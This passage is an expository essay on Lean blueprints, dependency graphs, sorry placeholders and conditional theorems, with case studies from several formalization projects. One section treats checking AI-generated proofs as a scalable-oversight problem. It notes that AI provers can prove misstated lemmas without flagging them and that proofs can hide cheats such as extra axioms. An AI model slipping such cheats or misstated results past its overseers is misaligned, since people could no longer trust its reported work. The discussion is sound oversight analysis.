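# Lean Blueprints and the Partial Formalization of Long Mathematical Arguments

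## Proof assistants, blueprints and the problem of checking long arguments

A Lean blueprint is a document that divides a long mathematical proof into definitions and lemmas (smaller results used to prove a larger one). Each piece is written in ordinary mathematical prose and linked to its counterpart in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. The blueprint also records which pieces the computer has accepted. Mathematicians built blueprints to divide up the work of formalization, which means rewriting mathematics in such a language. Until a project is finished, it is a partial formalization, in which the computer has accepted some pieces and others exist only in prose. Some projects remain partially formalized permanently.

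Blueprints now have a second use in checking proofs written by AI systems, as some of these proofs are longer than anyone is likely to read. With a blueprint, people judge what each piece claims while a program checks the proofs. It is far from obvious how much this helps when the AI system is better at mathematics than the people checking its work.

### Prose proofs and formal proofs

Mathematicians write journal proofs for other experts. They leave out steps that a trained reader can supply, cite earlier theorems without proving them again, and depend on referees to catch mistakes. In *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales, Harrison and colleagues define a formal proof as one in which every logical inference has been checked back to the axioms of mathematics, however obvious the step may look. In practice, a computer does the checking because there are too many inferences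 for a person to check.

For much of the twentieth century, few mathematicians expected serious theorems to be fully formalized. Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who rewrote large parts of their subject from its foundations, called the full formalization of mathematics "absolutely unrealizable". Hales replies in his 2012 book *Dense Sphere Packings* that formal proofs may be too long to print, but that computers do not have the limits of paper.

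According to Hales, Harrison and colleagues, turning a prose proof into a formal one takes two stages. Someone first expands the prose, filling in the obvious steps, the arguments left to the reader and the assumed background. Someone then transcribes the expanded text into a language that a computer can read. Most of the mathematical thinking happens in the first stage, and a blueprint is essentially a record of that stage.

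A theorem consists of a statement, which is the claim, and a proof, which is the argument that the claim is true. A computer can check that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to decide whether the statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has spent years on formalization, gives an example on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes a short Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. Lean accepts the definition, but the claim is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Any attempt to prove it will fail, but a person can still write it down and believe that it is Fermat's theorem.

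### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

Lean is a proof assistant, which is software that checks proofs. People write the definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Other proof assistants include Rocq (until recently called Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. The introduction to Lean's textbook distinguishes two ways a computer can help with a theorem, by finding a proof or by verifying one that somebody else has found. Programs that search for proofs are designed for speed and power, and they can have bugs. Proof assistants verify proofs, though Lean also has many automated tools that fill in routine steps.

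The tools that help users write Lean proofs do not need to be trustworthy, because Lean turns whatever a person or a tool writes into a fully detailed proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects it. A mistake in the tools can waste a user's time, but a false theorem gets through only if the kernel has a flaw. Lean's developers have kept the kernel small for this reason, and according to Lean's reference manual, other programmers have written independent versions of it.

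Formalizers build on existing libraries instead of starting from the bare axioms. A large community wrote Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, which has more than 1.5 million lines according to the manual for Lean 4.25. Human experts review contributions to Mathlib. This review matters more for definitions than for proofs, since the kernel checks the proofs anyway. Someone who states a theorem using only Mathlib's definitions can rely on other people having carefully examined what those definitions mean.

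A very small theorem shows how the parts fit together. It comes, with changed names, from a user's question in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), which preserves the Lean community's discussions:

```
theorem small_or_large (a b : Nat) : a ≤ b ∨ b + 1 ≤ a := by
  sorry
```

The first line holds the statement. For any natural numbers a and b, either a is at most b, or a is at least b + 1 (the symbol ∨ means "or"). The proof should follow the word `by`, and here there is none. The word `sorry` is a placeholder, which Mathlib's manual describes as a way to keep a syntactically correct skeleton while parts of a proof are missing. Lean lets the theorem stand but prints a warning. The finished version has the same first line:

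```
theorem small_or_large (a b : Nat) : a ≤ b ∨ b + 1 ≤ a := by
  omega
```

`omega` is an automated Lean procedure for simple arithmetic with whole numbers. It constructs a proof, the kernel checks it, and the warning disappears.

Now suppose that a second theorem uses the first:

```
theorem two_or_three (a : Nat) : a ≤ 2 ∨ 3 ≤ a := by
  exact small_or_large a 2
```

Lean accepts this whether or not anyone has replaced the `sorry` above it. Kyle Miller, answering the user in the Zulip archive, explained that when Lean applies a lemma, it uses only the lemma's statement, never its proof. One person can therefore work on the second theorem before anyone has proved the first. The missing proof can still be detected, because the command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem ultimately rests on, which shows whether it depends on an unproved lemma, even one several steps back.

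A blueprint applies this to proofs with hundreds of lemmas. Its authors write the whole argument in prose, cut it into pieces, and note which other pieces each one needs. Software then draws the dependency graph, in which each definition or lemma is a node and an arrow runs from it to whatever uses it. The graph ends at the headline theorem, the result that the project set out to prove. Watkins (2025), in *Proof assistants (part 2)*, describes one such graph turning green over about three weeks as volunteers filled in the proofs. Many of the volunteers were from outside the theorem's field, and some were not mathematicians. A contributor needs to understand one node and the statements of the nodes it depends on but, as Watkins notes, not how the entire proof works.

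### From the Kepler conjecture to leanblueprint

The term "blueprint" comes from a project that began after referees could not fully verify a long proof. In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs. Thomas Hales, with Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof in 1998. It had about 300 pages of text and depended on computer calculations that used more than 187,000 lines of code. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of twelve referees, and after four years its head reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. The editors of the journal issue that carried the proof in 2006 wrote that its structure "makes it hard for humans to check every step reliably".

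Hales responded by starting a project to produce a formal proof, called Flyspeck after the initials of "formal proof of Kepler". He and his colleagues estimated the work at about twenty person-years. The original text was a poor starting point, so Hales wrote what they called a blueprint edition, a second version of the proof with far more detail. They moved some 200 lemmas of elementary geometry, the parts that relied most on the reader's spatial intuition, into a separate collection that did not mention Kepler's problem. The rewriting also exposed a gap that had survived years of refereeing, well before the formal proof was complete. The 1998 proof assumed at one point that certain regions were simple polygons, and the argument that this lost no generality was incomplete. Hales and colleagues supplied the missing argument. Most of the other errors they list are minor.

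The blueprint edition grew into the 2012 book, subtitled *A Blueprint for Formal Proofs*. Hales calls it a blueprint "because it gives the design of the formal proof to be constructed". He broke long proofs into sequences of short claims, since several short proofs are easier to formalize than one intricate one. The book also assumes subjects, such as measure theory, that were already in the library of HOL Light, the proof assistant he used for the text. The code shrank to about 10,000 lines. The team finished the formal proof on August 10, 2014, according to the project's official account, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*.

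Hales's blueprint was a printed book, so it could not track which lemmas were done. Patrick Massot, a mathematician at Université Paris-Saclay, wrote leanblueprint, which can. His conference slides, *Coordinating large formalization projects* (Massot 2025), begin with the odd order theorem, a result in algebra that Georges Gonthier and a small core team formalized in Rocq. That team worked from very well understood mathematics and coordinated by email and in person. Flyspeck, which Massot places next, needed a major reworking of the paper proof and many more people, and the project paid cash bounties for 700 lemmas. Leanblueprint followed from a series of Lean projects. Its documentation, *Lean blueprints* on PyPI, dates it to 2020 and the Sphere Eversion Project, which formalized the theorem that a sphere can be turned inside out without creasing if the surface may pass through itself.

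Massot wanted blueprints to be written in LaTeX, the typesetting language that most mathematicians use, so that anyone could contribute. The web page generated from the source would link each item to its Lean version and show what to work on next. He describes three jobs for a blueprint: preparing the mathematics, managing and distributing the work, and refining the mathematics as the project goes along. All three concern people building a formal proof together. By September 2025 his slides listed 36 projects that used the tool.

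### Supervising an author stronger than the checker

Mathematicians cannot check every result their work depends on, so they have long relied on authors they know and journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes this as a "trust bottleneck". This reliance works badly for AI systems, which have no comparable track record with most readers and can produce papers faster than referees can read them. According to Buzzard, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once in October 2026, around 45% of them with some Lean code. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three of the papers that had none.

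AI had also become much better at formal proofs by then. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Hales had named the theorem in 2012 as one of two particular challenges still to be formalized. In November the startup Axiom Math announced a formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages. Formal proof also produced new mathematics that month, when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that the proof came with no human-readable paper.

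The people who receive such proofs are weak overseers. A weak overseer is a person or AI system that must judge work it could not have produced and cannot fully follow. Weakness is relative to the work, so an excellent number theorist can be a weak overseer of a proof in geometry, and an AI model can be one when it monitors a more capable model. AI safety researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Mathematics is an unusually good place to study it because a program can check whether a formal proof is valid, and few other fields have a comparable test.

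One alternative is to have other AI models read the prose, which can work well for finding errors. Torres reports that on the day of the Riemann announcement a mathematician posted a 940-page proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI, and that within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it. But a model that finds no problem gives much weaker assurance than a kernel does, because it may have missed an error. A model weaker than the author may miss precisely the errors that matter.

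A complete formal proof leaves people much less to check. The kernel checks every proof and confirms that the lemmas fit together, so a badly chosen intermediate lemma cannot undermine the conclusion. People still have to check the main theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, which takes skill. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, lists what somebody has to confirm about a collection of Lean code: that the proofs pass Lean's checks, that they contain no "cheats" such as extra axioms, and that the formal statements match the informal description of the results. Terence Tao, who has led several formalization projects, calls this "somewhat non-trivial", especially for an audience without expertise in Lean. The post announces a public registry of Lean-verified results, which would spare each reader from doing this work alone.

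A partial formalization leaves more for the overseer to check. If a lemma still rests on `sorry`, someone has to read its statement, decide whether it is true, and judge any prose argument for it, because a false lemma can make anything downstream provable. Anyone who checks such a node is in the same position as the Kepler referees, though with a much shorter text. How much a blueprint helps therefore depends on which nodes remain informal and whether one of them contains the hard part of the argument.

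## How a blueprint records a proof as a graph

A blueprint's web page shows its proof as a diagram, with rectangles for definitions, ellipses for lemmas and theorems, and arrows between them. Colours show how far the formalization has got, so an overseer can find the parts that still need a human reader. The diagram's reliability depends on where its information comes from. In leanblueprint, authors enter the arrows and the state of each node by hand. Some newer tools compute them from the Lean code, and in several projects the computed graph has exposed mistakes in the handmade one.

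### The source file

In a blueprint's LaTeX source, each definition, lemma or theorem has its own block of text, and each proof has another. The theorem below belongs to a small blueprint about addition, which comes, with changed names, from Zhu, Monticone and colleagues (2026), in *LeanArchitect*:

```
\begin{theorem}\label{thm:comm}
  \lean{plus_comm}
  \uses{def:plus}
  For all numbers $m$ and $n$, $m + n = n + m$.
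\end{theorem}

\begin{proof}
  \uses{lem:zero, lem:succ}
  Use induction on $n$. Lemma \ref{lem:zero} settles $n = 0$
  and Lemma \ref{lem:succ} settles the step to $n + 1$.
\end{proof}
```

The command `\lean` gives the name of the matching declaration, Lean's word for a named definition or theorem. The command `\uses` lists the nodes that a block depends on, and the software draws an arrow from each of them. A theorem's statement and its proof have separate lists. For example, stating that the order of addition does not matter requires only a definition of addition, while the proof also needs two lemmas. Someone can therefore write the statement in Lean before anyone has started on the lemmas.

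A third command, `\leanok`, is missing because nobody has written any Lean yet. Authors add it to a statement or proof once the Lean version exists, and Leanblueprint does not check that they have used it correctly. When Han (2023), in *CFP*, asked the Lean community how to improve the tool, Tao replied that `\leanok` changes the colour of the node, adds a checkmark to the text and does little else. He said that on a statement it means the Lean version is satisfactory and not a placeholder. A person has to judge this, because a first attempt at a statement can compile without being what its author wants to prove.

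The command `leanblueprint checkdecls` looks up every Lean name that follows `\lean` and reports any that it cannot find in the project or in a library such as Mathlib. This catches typos and names that have since changed. It does not compare the prose with the Lean statement or look for a `sorry`. According to Massot, this check is the only part of the software that contains Lean code. The rest, written in Python and JavaScript, turns LaTeX into web pages and draws the graph.

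The border of a node describes its statement and the background describes its proof. These are the main default colours:

| Appearance | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Orange border | The authors have marked the node as not ready, usually because the prose needs more work |
| Blue border | Everything the statement uses exists in Lean, so someone can write the Lean statement |
| Green border | The Lean statement exists |
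| Blue background | The statements that the proof uses exist in Lean, so someone can write the Lean proof |
| Green background | The Lean proof exists |
| Dark green background | The Lean proof exists, and so do the proofs of everything it depends on |
| Dark green border | The node is already in Mathlib |

A definition has no proof, so its background turns light green once the definition exists in Lean. The orange border and the darker background date from January 2024, when Massot (2024) announced them in *blueprint changes*. Before then, a theorem with a complete proof looked the same as one that still depended on an unproved lemma.

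### Five nodes from draft to completion

The blueprint about addition has two definitions, two lemmas and a theorem. The first definition builds the natural numbers from zero by repeatedly adding one. The second defines addition by the rules m + 0 = m and m + (n + 1) = (m + n) + 1. Both rules work on the number on the right, so the corresponding facts about the number on the left, 0 + n = n and (m + 1) + n = (m + n) + 1, have to be proved as lemmas. The theorem is that m + n = n + m.

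| Node | Prose only | Definitions in Lean | Statements in Lean | One lemma unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | blue | light green | light green | light green |
| Addition | no colour | light green | light green | light green |
| 0 + n = n | no colour | blue border, blue background | green border, blue background | dark green |
| (m + 1) + n = (m + n) + 1 | no colour | blue border, blue background | green border, blue background | green border, blue background |
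| m + n = n + m | no colour | blue border | green border, blue background | green |

In the first draft, only the definition of the numbers is ready for Lean, because every other node depends on it. Once somebody has written both definitions, others can state the lemmas and the theorem. At that point the lemmas already have a blue background, since their proofs use only the definitions. The theorem gets one only when both lemmas have Lean statements, but it does not have to wait for their proofs. The last column of the table corresponds to this code:

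```
inductive Num where
  | zero
  | succ (n : Num)

def plus (m : Num) : Num → Num
  | .zero => m
  | .succ n => .succ (plus m n)

theorem zero_plus (n : Num) : plus .zero n = n := by
  induction n <;> simp [*, plus]

theorem succ_plus (m n : Num) :
    plus (.succ m) n = .succ (plus m n) := by
  sorry

theorem plus_comm (m n : Num) : plus m n = plus n m := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp [plus, zero_plus]
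  | succ n ih => simp [plus, succ_plus, ih]
```

Here `succ` adds one to a number, and `simp` is a Lean procedure that simplifies a goal using the facts in the brackets. The proof of `plus_comm` cites `succ_plus`, which still has a `sorry` in place of its proof. To finish the project, someone replaces the `sorry` with `induction n <;> simp [*, plus]` and adds the last `\leanok` to the LaTeX. The lemma and the theorem then turn dark green in the graph.

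In real projects, theorems often turn green before the lemmas they use. Yaël Dillies, replying to Han, said this commonly happens because a lemma turns out to be harder than expected or because somebody writes the consequences of a big theorem before the theorem itself.

### Theorems that rest on unproved lemmas

While `succ_plus` lacks a proof, `plus_comm` is a conditional theorem, which holds if the lemma holds. The condition becomes visible when the lemma appears as an assumption of the theorem:

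```
theorem plus_comm_if
    (h : ∀ m n : Num, plus (.succ m) n = .succ (plus m n))
    (m n : Num) : plus m n = plus n m := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp [plus, zero_plus]
  | succ n ih => simp [plus, h, ih]
```

Lean accepts this version without a warning. It contains no `sorry`, and it is a correct theorem whether or not the assumption `h` is true.

Suppose that all the definitions are complete and that the only unproved statements used in the proof of a theorem T are k lemmas, A₁ to Aₖ, marked `sorry`. The kernel has then in effect checked that T holds if A₁ to Aₖ all hold. A reviewer who is satisfied that those k statements are true can accept T without reading any of the proofs that derive T from them. The command `#print axioms` shows only that T depends on a `sorry` somewhere, whereas the graph shows which lemmas are missing proofs.

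The project PrimeNumberTheoremAnd, which Tao runs with the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, has produced a substantial theorem of this kind. A number is highly abundant if its divisors add up to more than those of any smaller number. The theorem says that the least common multiple of 1, 2, …, n is not highly abundant once n exceeds 89,693². The proof needs the number theorist Pierre Dusart's estimate for primes in short intervals. According to Tao (2026), *Update on tertiary estimate projects*, that estimate has a Lean statement but no blueprint for its proof. By January 24, 2026, according to Tao's project log in the Zulip Chat Archive, the team had a complete proof conditional on Dusart's result, which they were very far from being able to formalize. Anyone who trusts Dusart's result and the Lean statement of it can accept the theorem.

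A conditional theorem gives no evidence that its assumptions are true. One lemma in the same argument stated an inequality containing the constant 3.37. Pietro Monticone, one of LeanArchitect's developers, gave the lemma to Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, and it immediately proved the inequality false. Tao replied that small factors in the formula had accumulated and that the argument had room for a smaller constant. Before the error was found, someone could have written a correct Lean proof of the final theorem from the false inequality without establishing the theorem.

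Correcting an unproved statement can also break finished proofs that depend on it. Kontorovich found that a lemma about choosing three large primes was missing a minus sign. When he corrected it, a Lean proof that used the old version stopped working. Tao patched that proof with a new `sorry`, which Monticone removed later the same day.

Even a lemma with a complete proof may have the wrong statement. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an inequality for the same argument that Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaProof quickly proved. The inequality was meant to contain n^(3/2), but Lean interpreted 3/2 as division of natural numbers, which rounds down, so the term became n¹. Tao had not reviewed the statement carefully enough, and the mistake was pointed out in another contribution to the project. He expected such errors to surface eventually, when somebody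 tried to use the lemma elsewhere, so long as the final theorems were stated correctly. But that happens only if the later step is also done in Lean, because in a prose proof readers can use the intended inequality without noticing that Lean proved a different one.

### Declared and inferred edges

Authors declare the arrows in a leanblueprint graph with `\uses`. The arrows record what the prose argument is supposed to depend on, and authors can write them before any Lean code exists. Someone replying to Han suggested deriving the arrows from `\ref`, LaTeX's ordinary cross-reference command. Massot objected that this would miss many links. Johan Commelin, another Lean contributor, pointed out that mathematicians rarely write a `\ref` when they use a definition, and sometimes refer ahead to results the proof does not need.

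Tao deleted some handmade edges to basic definitions, such as that of entropy, because they cluttered the graph. Since January 2024, leanblueprint has by default left out a direct arrow from A to C if A leads to B and B leads to C. This makes the graph easier to read, but it may no longer show every direct dependency. In 2023 Massot confirmed that the software did not check declared edges for loops, in which a lemma would depend on itself through others.

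LeanArchitect, a Lean package that Zhu and colleagues describe, computes the edges instead. It works alongside leanblueprint. Users put the tag `@[blueprint]` on each Lean declaration that should be a node, and they can write the prose next to it. LeanArchitect then follows the declaration's references, and their references in turn, stopping along each path at another tagged declaration or an axiom. It infers an edge between the original declaration and each tagged declaration it reaches. It searches the statement and the proof separately, so the two kinds of dependency stay distinct.

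An inferred edge records what Lean used, even if nobody wrote it down. In the original version of the addition example, Zhu and colleagues tell Lean to apply the lemma 0 + n = n automatically whenever `simp` runs. The proof that the order of addition does not matter uses that lemma without naming it, and LeanArchitect still draws the arrow. LeanArchitect has much less to search in an unfinished proof, so authors can write `sorry_using` and list the lemmas they expect to need. Arrows into unproved nodes may therefore still be declared rather than inferred. Authors can also add or remove edges by hand.

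LeanArchitect also sets `\leanok`, which marks a proof as complete, if the search finds no `sorry`. Because the search stops at tagged nodes, a proof that uses an unproved lemma is still marked complete if that lemma has its own node. If the `sorry` is in an untagged helper lemma, the proof is not marked complete. Monticone explained to Tao that when several Lean theorems share one node, the node counts as complete only if none of them contains a `sorry`.

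LeanArchitect changes what `\leanok` means on a statement. Tao had described the mark as a judgement that the Lean version is satisfactory, but LeanArchitect adds it whenever the statement compiles and the search finds no `sorry`. Under LeanArchitect, a green border therefore shows that a Lean statement exists, but not that anyone has compared it with the prose, so an overseer needs to know which tool produced the graph.

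PrimeNumberTheoremAnd was the first outside project to adopt LeanArchitect, in January 2026. The conversion took its developers about a day, though contributors with pending changes had to update them by hand. Tao called the automatic colouring "very pleasant" for the project's maintainers.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a conversion script on the blueprints of five projects: Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, Brownian motion, Infinity Cosmos (a project in category theory), Fermat's Last Theorem and PrimeNumberTheoremAnd. The script needs `checkdecls` to pass first, according to the instructions on Reservoir, Lean's package index. It converted the projects successfully for the most part, and the new graphs differed from the old ones in several places:

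- The Carleson blueprint contained an isolated node, a theorem that nothing used. The Lean proof relied on a closely related theorem instead.
- The Brownian motion blueprint lacked an edge, so a lemma that the project needed appeared to be unused.
- Some theorems were already in Mathlib, but their authors had not marked them.
- In Infinity Cosmos, the authors had put `\leanok` and `\uses` only on statements and never on proofs.

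Zhu and colleagues give these errors as examples and do not count the wrong nodes or edges, so the error rate of handmade graphs remains unknown. None of the errors made a Lean proof invalid, because the kernel does not read the blueprint. They would mainly mislead people who rely on the graph to decide which lemmas matter. LeanArchitect cannot assign one Lean declaration to two nodes, and authors still have to manage by hand any node that exists only in prose.

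### How a missing edge exposed a wrong statement

PrimeNumberTheoremAnd includes work on Erdős problem 392, which asks for the fewest numbers, each no larger than n², whose product is n! (1 × 2 × … × n). The proof starts with an approximate factorization and bounds its errors one range of primes at a time. Tao (2026) listed eleven nodes that were still open in *Explicit estimates, outstanding tasks v2*. One of them adds up the bounds from eight earlier theorems, and the last combines the six nodes before it. A reader who knows this plan can roughly predict which arrows the graph will contain.

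An AI system proved one of the lemmas, and Lean accepted the proof. According to Zhu and colleagues, the graph of inferred edges then showed that the proof did not depend on the surrounding lemmas. Tao noticed this and concluded that the lemma's statement was wrong. The statement was valid Lean but did not express the intended claim. Declared edges would have shown the planned dependencies regardless of what the proof used.

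Mistakes of this kind are harder to find than false statements, which are usually discovered when somebody tries to prove them. Aristotle disproved another lemma in the Erdős work by finding a counterexample with n = 9. If a statement is true but is not the one intended, a prover can prove it, and its node turns green like any other. An AI prover may not point out that a lemma was suspiciously easy, as a person might.

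A missing edge does not prove an error, however. Elsewhere in the project, Aristotle proved a lemma about integrals without using an earlier lemma that Harald Helfgott, the number theorist who supplied the argument, expected it to use. The proof took a detour of several hundred lines, but the result was correct. A wrong statement can also have all the expected edges, for example when its only mistake is a sign. The check worked for Erdős 392 because Tao had designed the argument and knew which steps should depend on which. An overseer who receives both the plan and the Lean code from an AI system can still compare the declared graph with the inferred one, but has to work out whether a difference matters.

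### Related tools

Verso Blueprint, which Lean's developers started in February 2026, replaces LaTeX as the main format with Verso, a system for writing documents in Lean. Authors can place Lean code directly beneath the statement it belongs to. According to leanprover's *Verso Blueprint* (2026), the software computes progress from the Lean code, including any `sorry`, and produces a graph and a summary page. Authors can also give a node an owner and a priority. The developers list trial versions of the blueprints for Fermat's Last Theorem and sphere packing.

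A version for the proof assistant Rocq is much closer to the original. PyPI's *Rocq blueprints* describes a copy of leanblueprint that replaces `\lean` and `\leanok` with `\rocq` and `\rocqok` and keeps the same colours. Its documentation lists no equivalent of `checkdecls`, so users have to check for misspelled names themselves.

### Projects too large for one graph

Massot reported in 2025 that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was too big for a single dependency graph. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, an earlier project to formalize a theorem by Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen, had already used two. The software can lay out thousands of nodes, but a person cannot follow the arrows, and removing redundant ones helps only to a limited extent. Massot described a better solution as work in progress.

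Splitting the graph makes each part easier to read, but hides the dependencies between parts. Conditional theorems are a natural place to split it. PrimeNumberTheoremAnd divides its estimates into three layers, each of which uses results from the layer before. Dusart's estimate is in the middle layer, and the theorem about least common multiples is in the last. The team could finish the last layer by assuming the estimate and leaving its proof to a separate graph. That separate graph must then end with exactly the statement that the first graph assumes. The statements are sure to match if both graphs refer to the same Lean declaration, but somebody has to compare them if one graph has only a prose version.

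## How teams of mathematicians have used blueprints

A blueprint lets someone prove one lemma without following the rest of the argument. Several teams have relied on this since 2020. Their projects differed in who divided the proof into parts, who wrote the Lean statements and how much mathematics the volunteers needed to know.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked for a formal proof of one of his theorems. He and Dustin Clausen were developing condensed mathematics, which they proposed as a replacement for topological spaces, the usual setting for limits and continuity. The theorem states that certain groups, called Ext groups, are zero. The theory needed this result to be useful in functional analysis, the study of spaces of functions.

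Scholze wrote in *Liquid tensor experiment* that being 99.9% sure of the theorem was not enough, because others would use it without reading its proof and a mistake could go unnoticed. He thought nobody else had dared to look at the details, and the study groups he knew of had all stopped before reaching them. His earlier proof of another conjecture had also convinced some top mathematicians before it turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

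Johan Commelin had asked Scholze to make the request public. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Commelin feared that he would spend two years on the proof and that other mathematicians would not care because Scholze had already proved the theorem.

Commelin and Adam Topaz led a group of about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists. The proof combines category theory, analysis and topology, and one key step uses combinatorics and convex geometry. Scholze said that while looking for it he could not keep all the objects in his "RAM". Commelin (2022) announced in *blogpost* that the group had finished on July 14, 2022, a year and a half after Scholze's request.

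Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, explain how people worked on such a proof without holding all of it in mind. `sorry` can stand in for a definition as well as a proof, so before anyone had defined Ext groups in Lean, the team could write a placeholder and state the properties that Ext groups should have. One property identifies the zeroth Ext group with an ordinary group of maps, and another is a long exact sequence, a standard tool for relating different Ext groups. Other contributors could use these properties immediately, while somebody else worked on the definition.

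This also made it easier to change the definition. The team had first defined Ext groups for single objects and later needed them for complexes, which are sequences of objects. After such a change, proofs that use only the stated properties should still work, and Lean reports any that fail.

Someone still had to know which properties to require. Commelin and Topaz point out that if Ext were defined to be always zero, the final theorem would be trivial. To guard against such mistakes, the team wrote a folder of examples, one of which calculates an Ext group that should not be zero. The Lean community describes the folder as a set of sanity checks for mathematicians with minimal Lean experience.

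### The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project

The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, or PFR, concerns sets of vectors whose entries are 0 or 1, added with the rule 1 + 1 = 0. Roughly, if such a set grows little under addition, it can be covered by a few shifted copies of a subspace, a very regular kind of set. More precisely, let A be a non-empty set of these vectors, and let A + A be the set of all sums of two members of A. If A + A has at most K times as many members as A, then A can be covered by at most 2K¹² shifted copies of some subspace no larger than A. Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved the conjecture in a 33-page paper in November 2023.

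A reader of the paper would take it for granted that A is non-empty, but the theorem cannot be proved in Lean without this condition. The empty set satisfies the condition on A + A, but every subspace contains the zero vector, so no subspace is as small as the empty set. The project's page, *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, includes the non-emptiness condition in its statement of the theorem.

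Yaël Dillies got the project running in 48 hours, and Tao began to fill in the blueprint on November 15. Tao described his first Lean entries in *Blueprint is starting!* (2023) as stubs with little more than a name and a description. Massot told him that writing the blueprint and stating lemmas was the best way to attract help, and warned that some statements would be slightly wrong and others correct but not quite what the proof needed.

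Tao suggested starting near the end of the argument. The paper takes about a page to derive the conjecture from a version stated in terms of entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in a random variable. Volunteers could formalize that page once someone had stated the entropy version in Lean, long before anyone had proved it there.

The graph looked about half finished by November 20. Dillies cautioned that this overstated progress because every small lemma about entropy had its own node. Tao replied that many of the later theorems needed only about half a dozen of those lemmas and some algebra. The project finished on December 5, three weeks after it began.

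Tao thanked 19 contributors by name, and Watkins puts the total at about thirty. In *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?* (2023), Tao estimated that he had written about 5% of the lines of code. He had spent most of his time organizing the blueprint and coordinating the contributors, which he had not expected.

The "obvious" technical steps took longest to formalize, especially the basic properties of independent random variables, while the most interesting mathematics was relatively easy. Rémy Degenne contributed more than 5,000 lines and thought that none of them had anything to do with the main part of the paper. They covered background facts about entropy from an appendix. Degenne needed to know probability and Mathlib, but he did not need to follow the proof of the conjecture.

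The formalization uncovered only very minor typos in the paper, which its authors had already checked several times. The blueprint, which was a new text, had more mistakes, all easy to fix. Some entries omitted standard assumptions, such as measurability, a technical condition needed to assign probabilities. The dependency graph was also wrong in places.

Coordination caused some trouble too. Two people once worked on the same node, and Tao broke the shared code several times by skipping the automatic checks. Degenne considered those checks essential because a change that looks harmless can break ten other files.

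While the project was under way, Tao (2023) wrote that Lean and the blueprint had achieved a remarkable amount of "decoupling". Contributors could prove a lemma without fully understanding the overall structure of the proof, mathematicians who did understand it could write the blueprint without knowing how Lean works, and Lean experts could improve the code without knowing the field. Two people from different backgrounds could also discuss a single, precisely stated step.

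Whether an outsider could formalize a single lemma without its context depended on the quality of the blueprint. Floris van Doorn, one of the formalizers, said it was not easy to write a proof in enough detail for this. Terence Tao compared the blueprint to a program in "Lean pseudocode" that people, rather than computers, compile.

Massot warned against expecting every project to go this fast. Scholze or Tao could have 15 people working on a new project instantly, but the sphere eversion project and one on a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem had taken much longer. PFR also relied on relatively little earlier mathematics. Kevin Buzzard contrasted such work with modern algebraic number theory, where one paper may depend on thousands of pages of earlier results.

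### Carleson's theorem

In 1966 Lennart Carleson published a proof that the Fourier series of a continuous function, which represents the function as a sum of waves, converges at almost every point. In *Carleson operators on doubling metric measure spaces*, Becker, van Doorn and colleagues (2024) proved a new generalization and derived the classical theorem from it. Their text is more than 120 pages long and detailed enough to serve as a blueprint. A 2025 paper with the same title, written for ordinary readers, has a forty-page proof.

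Five mathematicians divided the proof into smaller parts before the Lean project started. One of them, van Doorn, took charge of the Lean statements. He reported in *Milestones* (van Doorn 2025) that he had finished stating every lemma in the blueprint in Lean by late May 2025. By then, volunteers had proved 143 of the blueprint's 179 lemmas and theorems.

Those numbers made the project look closer to completion than it was. The code still contained 88 uses of `sorry`, more than twice the number of unproved results, partly because one lemma in the blueprint could correspond to several in Lean, up to 21. Commelin and Topaz had proposed weighting each `sorry` by its estimated difficulty, so that a team could track the work remaining instead of counting nodes.

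The team finished in July 2025, less than 13 months after launching the project. In *Project Finish* (van Doorn 2025), van Doorn named 12 major contributors and said he would add them as coauthors of the blueprint. This partly answered a question Commelin had raised when PFR ended, about how mathematicians would credit people who formalize proofs.

*Carleson Blueprint* describes contributors' changes to the text as minor corrections, modifications and extensions. A more lasting difficulty was that the team had proved some results only in a form that suited this proof. One was a bound on the Hardy–Littlewood maximal function, which records the largest average of a function around each point and is useful throughout analysis. In *Floris van Doorn* (Degenne, 2026), van Doorn said that Mathlib would certainly want this function but that the project had used a non-standard "finite" version. A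 contributor who saw only one node had no reason to question that choice.

Before the project ended, van Doorn also planned for readers who would not examine the whole development. In *Finalizing Tasks* (2025), he wrote that he wanted one file to contain the three final statements and only the definitions they use, so that people could check them as easily as possible.

### The Equational Theories Project

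The Equational Theories Project had no long proof to divide. It studied magmas, which are sets with an operation that combines any two members to give a member of the set. The operation need not obey any other rules. An equational law is an equation, such as x · y = y · x, that a magma may or may not obey. For any two laws, one can ask whether every magma that obeys the first must obey the second.

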